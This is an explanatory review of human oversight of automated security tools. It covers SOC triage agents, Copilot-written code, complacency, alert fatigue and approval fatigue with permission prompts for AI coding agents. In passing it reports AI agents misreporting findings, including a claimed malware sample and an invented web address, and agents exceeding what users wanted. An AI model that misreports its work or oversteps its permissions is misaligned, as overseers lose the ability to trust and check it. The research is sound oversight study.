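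The same rates give rough totals for all 1,000 emails:

| Arrangement | Threats caught, of 200 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| People review only the flagged emails | 141 | 22 | 9 |
| People review everything and see the verdicts | 162 | 128 | 33 |
| People review everything without the agent | 164 | 285 | 38 |

People reviewing the "safe" emails spend a little over an hour and raise about five false alarms for each threat they find. Leaving time aside, the review is worthwhile if a missed threat does more harm than five false alarms. Bono's scoring treats a missed threat as four times as harmful as a false alarm, so by that measure the review does slightly more harm than good. A company that fears a single stolen password could reasonably set the ratio much higher.

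Reviewing the flagged emails looks worse by the same scoring. Analysts correct about 18 of the agent's false alarms but wrongly dismiss about 19 real threats. If reviewing the "safe" emails is not worth a person's time, the trial's figures suggest that reviewing the flagged ones is not either. But these analysts were outsiders who had only a folder of files to work from. A company's own staff might know that a supplier really had changed its bank, or could call the supplier to ask.

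Two more points support Bono's conclusion. The planted misses were emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and controls found 83% of them. Emails that the agent really misclassifies are probably harder for people too, so the estimates of 22 and 33 catches are probably too high. Reported phishing may also be rarer than one email in five. At the original 12%, reviewing the "safe" pile would find about 13 threats in 27 hours, or one every two hours.

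But a company that never looks at the "safe" pile has no routine way to find out how often its agent misses a threat. An attacker who learns how to get past the agent would then face no human check on reported emails. A company could guard against this by having people review a random sample, which would take far less than 25 hours.

### Drafts and verdicts in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied reliance on AI in real work, using records from an agent they had built for a university's SOC. They compared 108 of the agent's draft reports with the reports that six experienced analysts filed. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and could ignore its output.

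The analysts reused all or part of the agent's text on 98 tickets, or 91%, but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted its recommended action and filed the report without one, often changing little else. Therefore, when people reuse much of an AI's text, that is weak evidence that they accept its judgment.

The agent and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases, and each time the agent had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only one of the seven to be a clear mistake by the agent. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Malware that steals data uses such sites, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample for reference. The agent reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it had noted in its own draft that it found no matching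 activity there.

The other six could reasonably have been judged either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no reason to act. Whether a blocked attack counts as benign is partly a question of labelling.

Analysts also knew things that the agent could not look up. The agent rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of these came from a rule that fires when a device uses a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that this was normal on a network full of students' own devices, but the same assumption might lead them to dismiss an alert about an intruder's tunnel.

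The study's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. They lowered 34 of its 70 uncertain or malicious verdicts and raised only two, both from uncertain to malicious. This is consistent with Bono's trial, where a "safe" verdict changed analysts' answers more than a "malicious" one did. But the agent may have been right all 38 times, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Nobody independently re-investigated the tickets, so the study cannot show whether the agent and the analysts missed the same attack.

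Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much. They note that analysts distrusted the agent until it attached screenshots of its lookups. Analysts gave it three tickets in the four weeks before that change and 105 in the nine weeks after. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that the agent checked the right source or understood the result. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking the agent where the address came from. The researchers had the full logs and found no other fabrication, but analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets.

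The agent was also an unofficial experiment that analysts used at their own risk, and the researchers expect that this encouraged caution. Towards the end, one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That trust may have been well founded, but the remark suggests that the analyst was no longer practising the work without the agent.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar move from scepticism to regular use. Two of the researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, building AI tools with its staff. The paper also cites an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. An analyst who files an unedited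 draft may therefore pass on an incomplete account even if its verdict is right.

### What analysts ask for, and what they admit

Analysts can also use a language model without asking it for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data or polishing their writing. Ndichu and colleagues report that the largest group of questions, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing computer commands.

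Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the important decisions for themselves. This may be partly because GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data. A model's explanation can also determine an analyst's decision without including a verdict. If the model wrongly describes a command as routine maintenance, an analyst who believes it may close the alert. Singh and colleagues examined what analysts asked, but did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or how they affected decisions.

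Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output. One manager said people get used to a tool that works, and then "they skip the review, because it's easier".

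The participants' reasons for skipping checks included time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity, and explanations that sound logical even when wrong. Some also felt less accountable when an AI shared the decision. Lack of expertise was another reason, which complicates training. Some practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the model helped junior staff most.

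Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. Bono's results partly support this, because analysts given wrong "safe" verdicts made many more mistakes than controls did, while wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. But aware analysts still accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, so the human check would fail to catch about half of the added false alarms. The interviews cannot show how common over-reliance is, because the researchers put it on the list of risks themselves and people may understate how often they skip a check.

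*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model affected non-experts' ability to spot phishing emails (34 participants) and detect intrusions in network data (24 participants). With the model's help, people raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted its suggestions more readily when these were worded confidently, whether or not they were right. Each person judged only six emails or four network samples, half of them with the model's help. Everyone in the intrusion task worked without the model first, so practice may explain some of the improvement there.

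*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports a similar effect of assertive wording in a simulated SOC. It also reports that early correct advice led people to accept later advice almost automatically, while early mistakes made them sceptical for the rest of the session. This is plausible but poorly supported. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, and it describes everyone as seeing the same alerts and advice in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have seen early mistakes.

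### Accepting code that an AI wrote

A developer who uses an AI to write code also has to check it. Running the code is not enough, because it may work perfectly and still be insecure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks: setting up an encrypted connection to a server, and letting a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and one without any AI. All of them knew the researchers would assess security.

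Nobody produced a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. None of the programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name.

In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and their average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Copilot did not make the code significantly less secure, but it doubled the number of insecure programs that worked and that someone might therefore use.

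Few developers recognised the problem. They acknowledged that their solution was insecure on eight of 44 occasions without Copilot and three of 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mousavi and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments with conflicting results. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues found at most a small increase in serious flaws, and Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on harder problems.

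These differences may come from the tasks and models as much as from the developers. In the 2026 study, Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which was several generations old by the end of that year. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, finds that coding assistants leave out security measures unless someone explicitly asks for them. Only two of the 44 developers in Mousavi's study deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but it still wrote code that would accept any server's certificate. Copilot corrected the code when the developer asked it to check its work.

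Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It did not fully repair any of the flaws in the Gmail programs and gave no warning for several of them.

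## Complacency: why people stop checking a system that usually works

The analysts and developers in those studies had to judge each verdict or program they were shown. But much security software runs in the background, deleting emails or closing alerts, and someone with other duties has to notice if it stops working properly. Complacency means checking such a system less often than its failure rate warrants, and so missing failures.

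Complacency ordinarily means a state of mind. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an aviation safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger. Human-factors researchers tend to define it more narrowly, in terms of behaviour. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a person is complacent if they monitor an automated system, check it less often than some standard requires, and perform worse as a result, usually by missing a failure. By this definition, an analyst who never opens the folder of deleted emails is not complacent if checking it is someone else's job, or if the filter errs so rarely that checking would waste time.

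Someone with automation bias lets an aid's answer decide a particular case, while a complacent person fails to monitor a system that may not have given any answer. The two overlap when a reviewer misses a phishing email because the filter raised no warning. Fatigue is a loss of capacity that rest restores, but a well-rested person can still be complacent. A complacent person is not necessarily lazy either, since they may be working hard at something else.

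### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. In the study, 40 people operated a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

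For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high (it caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions) or low (9 of 16) throughout. For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine was constant detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine kept changing. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes under automation.

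In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing.

Fatigue does not easily explain these results, because both groups in the main experiment did the same work for the same length of time. The gauges were not too hard to read either, since people with no other task read them very well. It took both competing work and a steady aid to produce the misses. A plausible explanation is that people settle into a routine with a steady aid, whereas one whose performance keeps changing gives them repeated reasons to look again.

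Even the better routine failed on one malfunction in eight, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to real work, in which the automation failed only once. About half the participants who had all three tasks to do missed that failure. Each participant faced only one failure, so the experiment is weak evidence of how any individual would do over time, but many people who monitor real systems will also get only one chance to catch a failure.

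### Where the attention goes

Experienced professionals show a similar loss. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulator with an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers who worked without it.

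Eye-tracking records from this work help explain the misses. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who found it. These records are useful because they measure how much controllers checked, separately from whether they found the conflict. They don't fully establish the cause, since controllers chose where to look, and those who looked less may have differed in other ways.

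Looking at the right place may not be enough to notice a failure. Duley and colleagues (1997) placed the automated gauges where participants were already looking to do their manual task, but participants still missed failures. Bainbridge had similarly observed that operators can write down readings without taking them in.

On this account, people shift their attention to the tasks they still do by hand. The moving target drifts off centre within seconds if they neglect it, whereas neglecting the automated gauges usually has no consequence because the automation deals with the problem. Each time they check the gauges and find nothing wrong, they have a little more reason to put off the next check.

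This is a problem for anyone who automates a job to free people for other work, because the other work draws their attention away from the automation. A SOC that lets software close routine alerts and gives its analysts a second queue has set up something like the three-task condition, even if it also asks them to "keep an eye on" the closed alerts. None of these experiments took place in a SOC, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

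If this account is right, setting aside an hour to review closed alerts should work better than telling people to keep watching them alongside their other work. With no other task during that hour, reviewers would be closer to the condition in which participants caught nearly every failure.

### How often people ought to check

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers were calling people complacent without showing how often they should have checked. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, argued that the label is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. Someone monitoring several instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even the best schedule leaves gaps in which a failure can occur. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the person checked too seldom.

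How often analysts should check a system depends on how it fails. Suppose a triage tool wrongly closes one alert in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If a check takes a minute and always reveals a mistake, finding one takes 1,000 minutes on average, or about 17 hours. The organisation should check every case if a missed alert would do more damage than losing 17 hours of work, and otherwise check none. Checking half the cases halves both the effort and the benefit, so it makes sense only if the analyst can tell which half is riskier.

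A lasting fault is different. Imagine that the tool breaks down once in every 1,000 cases on average, perhaps because a source of logs has gone silent, and then handles every case badly until someone notices. Checking every *n*th case costs *c*/*n* per case, where *c* is the cost of one check. If *p* is the chance of a breakdown at each case and *L* is the harm from each badly handled case, the expected harm per case is roughly *pL*(*n* − 1)/2, because a breakdown starts, on average, halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when

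*n* = √(2*c*/*pL*).

If a check takes one minute, the breakdown rate is 1 in 1,000, and each bad case causes harm equal to five minutes' work, then *n* is 20.

| Check every | Minutes of checking per 1,000 cases | Bad cases before someone notices | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20th case | 50 | 9.5 | 98 |
| 100th case | 10 | 49.5 | 258 |

So the ideal monitor leaves 95% of cases unchecked and still lets nine or ten bad ones through for each breakdown, which supports Moray's point. By the same standard, someone who checks every hundredth case is complacent, and someone who checks every case wastes most of their effort. Under the formula, a system that breaks down a tenth as often needs about a third as many checks, so a person who reduced their checks in proportion to the failures they saw would check too little.

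In practice, nobody in a SOC knows *p* very well, because missed attacks are rarely discovered. An attacker who finds a gap can also raise *p* overnight. Checks therefore also show whether the system has become less reliable, a benefit the formula leaves out. Someone who has stopped checking will keep relying on an old estimate of *p*.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigned penalties to the ways people divided their attention and worked out the best strategy. The best strategy in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the example above.

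The model, applied to data from earlier experiments, showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation used more effort than necessary to monitor it. But they became more efficient over time, which the paper concludes is inconsistent with complacency as the reason for their poor performance. This finding is evidence against the idea that people start out diligent and gradually slacken, but it is weaker evidence against the three-part definition, which requires only that people fall short of the standard and miss failures as a result.

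Moray's objection is also weaker against a comparison between groups than against a judgement about one person. In the 1993 experiment, both groups had the same gauges and the same competing work, but one detected far more failures than the other. This shows that the pattern of automation made a difference, even if the ideal checking rate is unknown. Without that rate, though, we can't rule out that some of the people with constant automation divided their attention sensibly and were unlucky.

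### Whether complacency explains anything

A more radical criticism is that the concept of complacency explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, a popular explanation that sounds scientific. They argue that such a model replaces one label with another without breaking it into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove it false, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

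There is plenty of evidence that writers explain complacency by substituting another label for it. SKYbrary lists seven things that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, contentment, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (an up-to-date understanding of what is going on). Replacing "complacency" with "self-satisfaction" does not tell an investigator what to look for, or how the state leads to a missed signal.

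Accident investigators also use the word "complacency" in cases that don't involve automation. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it analysed, going back to 2005. In one near miss, a team had walked safely along an open line in the morning and assumed they could do so again after lunch. They were not monitoring an automated system, so the experiments with gauges and radar displays are not evidence of why they made that decision.

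Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, also argues that blaming complacency is circular, a criticism he takes from John Flach. Investigators say a crew lost track of the situation because they were complacent, but their evidence of complacency is that the crew lost track of the situation. Dekker directs this criticism at the 2010 review's model, which links complacency to attention, and warns that such language has consequences outside the laboratory. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing an accident that killed two people.

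Complacency is a circular explanation when the only evidence for it is the miss itself. Metzger and Parasuraman had separate evidence, because they tracked where controllers looked as well as whether they found the conflict. The attentional account could also have been disproved. If people with only the gauges to watch had missed as many failures as people with three tasks, competing work could not have explained the misses. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers focus more on what people do than on inferred states of mind, and the best of these experiments already come close to that.

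Their criticism rules out some common uses of the word. After a breach, a manager may call an analyst complacent for closing the alert that mattered, but that judgement relies on hindsight. To support it, the manager would need to know how often the analyst opened such alerts, how often the tool's track record justified opening them, and how much time the rest of the queue left for doing so. SOC software often records enough to answer at least the first question. If all the analysts on the team check equally rarely, workload is a more likely explanation than any individual's character.

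Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that their field has treated variation in how people work as a defect to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation, when systems function only because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. This is a fair warning against answering every missed alert with a stricter checklist. But adaptation can also produce complacency. When a filter appears to be nearly always right, an analyst may adapt by spending time on other work instead of checking it.

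### Watching for something that rarely happens

A company that accepts the attentional account might give someone the single job of watching for failures, but that person's attention would still decline over time. In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge drew from Mackworth's work is thus the point by which performance has noticeably dropped, though most observers still caught most signals long afterwards.

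Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in tasks that involve watching automated systems, such as semi-automated trains. Sawyer and colleagues found it in network intrusion detection in 2014. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, notes that instruments may take over detection, but the same problem returns when they malfunction. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans.

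Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did well when monitoring was their only task, but their sessions lasted half an hour and the automation failed often enough to keep them occupied. Someone who watches a good triage tool all day might see no failure for weeks. Removing other work should help with complacency, but it won't make a long and uneventful watch easy.

### Rare threats are easier to miss

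Even in a short session, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools in a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. They become more willing to answer "nothing there" and may stop searching sooner. This is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare, and it also reduces false alarms. But an airport that measured its screeners' detection rate in a test full of weapons would overestimate the share they catch on an ordinary day.

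Some misses may occur because searchers see the target but respond too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers who could correct their previous answer caught many of their own mistakes. Wolfe's group later allowed corrections in a task closer to baggage screening and still found frequent misses for some kinds of rare target. A "go back" button, which the analysts in Bono's phishing trial did not have, might let people correct some errors, but probably not most of those in difficult images.

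The effect also appears in professional screeners. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport security officers on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The officers detected a larger share of threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. But they received feedback only in the high-frequency part, so frequency may not account for the whole difference. The officers had also just finished training, so the result does not show how experienced officers would perform.

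Very rare targets are hard to study in a laboratory, because a volunteer would have to examine thousands of images to see a handful of them. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points.

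The players were not screeners and had nothing at stake. They had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap. But the frequencies are for particular items, so a security analyst who finds fake login pages every day may still overlook a kind of attack that turns up once a year, even though attacks in general are common.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the same effect in email by giving participants simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and as attacks became rarer, accuracy again fell with the logarithm of their frequency. Each participant at the 1% rate saw only three attacks, so the result is reliable only as an average over many people. Sawyer and Hancock also pointed out that an attacker could create these conditions deliberately. For example,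 an attacker who sends a few well-chosen messages benefits from the long run of harmless ones before them.

### How a good filter makes the remaining threats harder to find

Sawyer and Hancock used the term "prevalence paradox" to describe how people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as software removes more of them. For example, if 500 of 10,000 emails are malicious and a filter removes 98% of the malicious ones, 10 remain among 9,510 emails. The share of emails that are malicious falls from 5% to about 0.1%.

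An organisation might have tested its readers when attacks were more frequent, found that they caught 80%, and so expect them to catch eight of the remaining ten. If the lower frequency cuts their detection rate to 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, they will catch four.

| | Attacks that reach readers | Attacks that readers miss | Emails read per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, readers catch 80% | 500 | 100 | 25 |
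| Filter, if readers still caught 80% | 10 | 2 | 1,189 |
| Filter, readers catch 40% | 10 | 6 | 2,378 |

The filter is still a great improvement, since it cuts the number of missed attacks from 100 to six. Anyone who multiplied the two safeguards' separate test results would wrongly expect only two, because the filter has changed the conditions under which the readers work. The six missed attacks will probably also be harder cases than the original 500, which would lower the readers' detection rate further.

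Automation can make threats more or less common among the items people still check. Software that clears harmless luggage and sends only suspicious bags to a screener raises the share of real threats among the images the screener sees. A triage agent that sorts emails into two piles can make threats common in one pile and rare in the other. In Bono's trial, analysts expected few threats among the emails marked safe and found few, which may be another reason they missed so many of the planted ones. Airports make threats appear more often by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

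## False alarms, ignored warnings and approval by habit

The errors described so far come mostly from trusting software too much. Frequent false alarms lead to the opposite error, because people stop responding even when the threat is real. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much and includes automation bias and complacency, from disuse, which is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because whoever set the sensitivity did not consider how rare the hazard is.

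### Why most security alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how accurate a detector must be when attacks are rare, using the example of a small network with a couple of dozen users. The network produces about a million log records a day and suffers perhaps two attempted intrusions, each affecting about 10 records, so about 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Suppose a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless records. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 20 of its roughly 1,020 alarms, or about 2%, would be real.

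Catching more attacks can't solve this, since the detector already catches all of them. If *p* is the share of records that belong to attacks, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless records it flags by mistake, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, most alarms are real only if *f* is smaller than *pd*. In this example, *f* would have to fall below 0.002%, a fiftieth of its original value. At 0.001%, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of attack records at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Whether people can believe an alarm therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of attacks the detector catches.

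Axelsson treated every 10 records as one event, which reduces the 1,000 false alarms to about 100 a day. He thought that if so few of the alarms were real, the person in charge would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this in computer security. His evidence came from power stations, mills and ships, and he took it to show that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

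Because attacks are so rare, the detector also looks more trustworthy than it is when it raises no alarm. If it flagged only two of the 20 attack records, the other 18 would be among about 999,000 unflagged records, and more than 99.99% of those would still be harmless. So people learn from experience to doubt its alarms but assume that unflagged records are safe, even if it misses most attacks.

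Ignoring an alarm counts as disuse only if responding would have been worth the effort. When one alarm in 10,000 is real and each check takes ten minutes, finding an attack takes about 1,700 hours of checking. An analyst who leaves most of those alarms unopened may be making a sensible choice.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way.

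Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. They also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when it left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid and a quarter had a perfect one. Another quarter had an aid that announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The rest had an aid that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students with an imperfect aid which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

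| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for telling failures from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond when the aid announced the failure | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Acted on real alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Accepted the aid's silence when nothing was wrong | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

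False alarms clearly reduced compliance, but students mostly responded more slowly rather than ignoring the aid. They took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as the group with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. More than half of this aid's alarms were real, a far higher share than most security tools achieve, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when nearly every alarm is false.

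Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves, and accepted the lack of an alarm for only 5% of the failures it missed. As a result, they did worse on the joystick task than students with a perfect aid.

False alarms may also have reduced reliance. In the joystick task, students whose aid gave false alarms kept the target less well centred even while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable. But the false-alarm group accepted correct silences almost as often as the perfect-aid group did, so the evidence of lower reliance comes mainly from the joystick task, and each group had eight people.

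Overall, the aid with false alarms harmed performance more than the aid with misses. Students with the false-alarm aid detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid, while the aid with misses made no statistically significant difference to either measure. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), similarly found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Designers nevertheless tend to make alarms very sensitive because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

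Misses can still do harm in security work. The students learned of every miss within 30 seconds and adjusted, but SOC analysts seldom learn of a miss, so they have little reason to start watching for the threats their tools overlook.

### Alert fatigue

In a SOC, the effect of too many poor alerts is usually called alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it by the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the rate of false alarms, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A team has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what the team can tolerate.

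Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand, but they attributed most of these to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to find but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, an administrator who scans the company's own network may look exactly like an intruder. A more accurate detector would still raise that alert unless it had data on who was allowed to run scans. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

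Yang, Iyer, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one organisation's SOC over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. They compared these with the organisation's records, which listed 11 successful attacks in that period. Their study is the source of the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The records cannot include attacks that nobody discovered, so the true share of real alerts may be somewhat higher.

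Figures from vendors need more caution. A 2026 Ponemon Institute survey reported that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day and has seven staff who investigate 37% of them. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, paid for the survey, as TechSpective points out. At those averages, each person would investigate about 230 alerts a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Either "investigated" often means little more than a glance, or the combined averages don't describe a typical organisation. The average of 4,330 alerts is also far below the 79,000 a day in Yang's SOC, partly because organisations differ in size and in what they count as an alert.

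By 2026, researchers had built filters that remove much of this load. In a survey, Ndichu and colleagues report that one system, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Another system cut false alarms by 53% in a company's logs. However, they found little evidence on how such filters perform over time in working SOCs.

Even a filter that cuts alerts by 90% can also leave analysts with almost nothing but false alarms. In the earlier invented SOC with 100,000 alerts, 10 of them real, removing 90,000 harmless alerts and keeping all the real ones raises the share of real alerts from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The smaller workload is valuable in itself, but for half the alerts to be real, the filter would have to leave only 20.

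### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is a kind of alarm too, because it interrupts someone who must then decide whether an action is safe. Edwards and colleagues used the example of firewall pop-ups in the 2000s, when people had to decide whether to allow connections they had no means of judging. The problem has returned with AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on the user's computer. Many need the user's permission before doing anything that might cause damage.

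Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that users of the company's agent, Claude Code, could develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported approval rates of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules approving some commands in advance, often rules so broad that almost anything could run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's own users let its agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program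 can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule removes most of the protection.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users granted it more autonomy. The increase could reflect justified trust, growing complacency or both.

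### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate is not evidence that users approve by habit if nearly all the requests are harmless. For example, three users might each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

| User | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each request and refuses only the dangerous ones | 99% | 10 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | 0.3 on average |
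| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

The careful user approves more requests than the random one, so a lower approval rate does not necessarily mean better checking either.

Most real requests are probably fine, judging by OpenAI's figures. Trębacz and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a sample of requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But in a separate test on invented cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer let through about one in ten.

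Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap can't be used to work out how many commands they should have refused.

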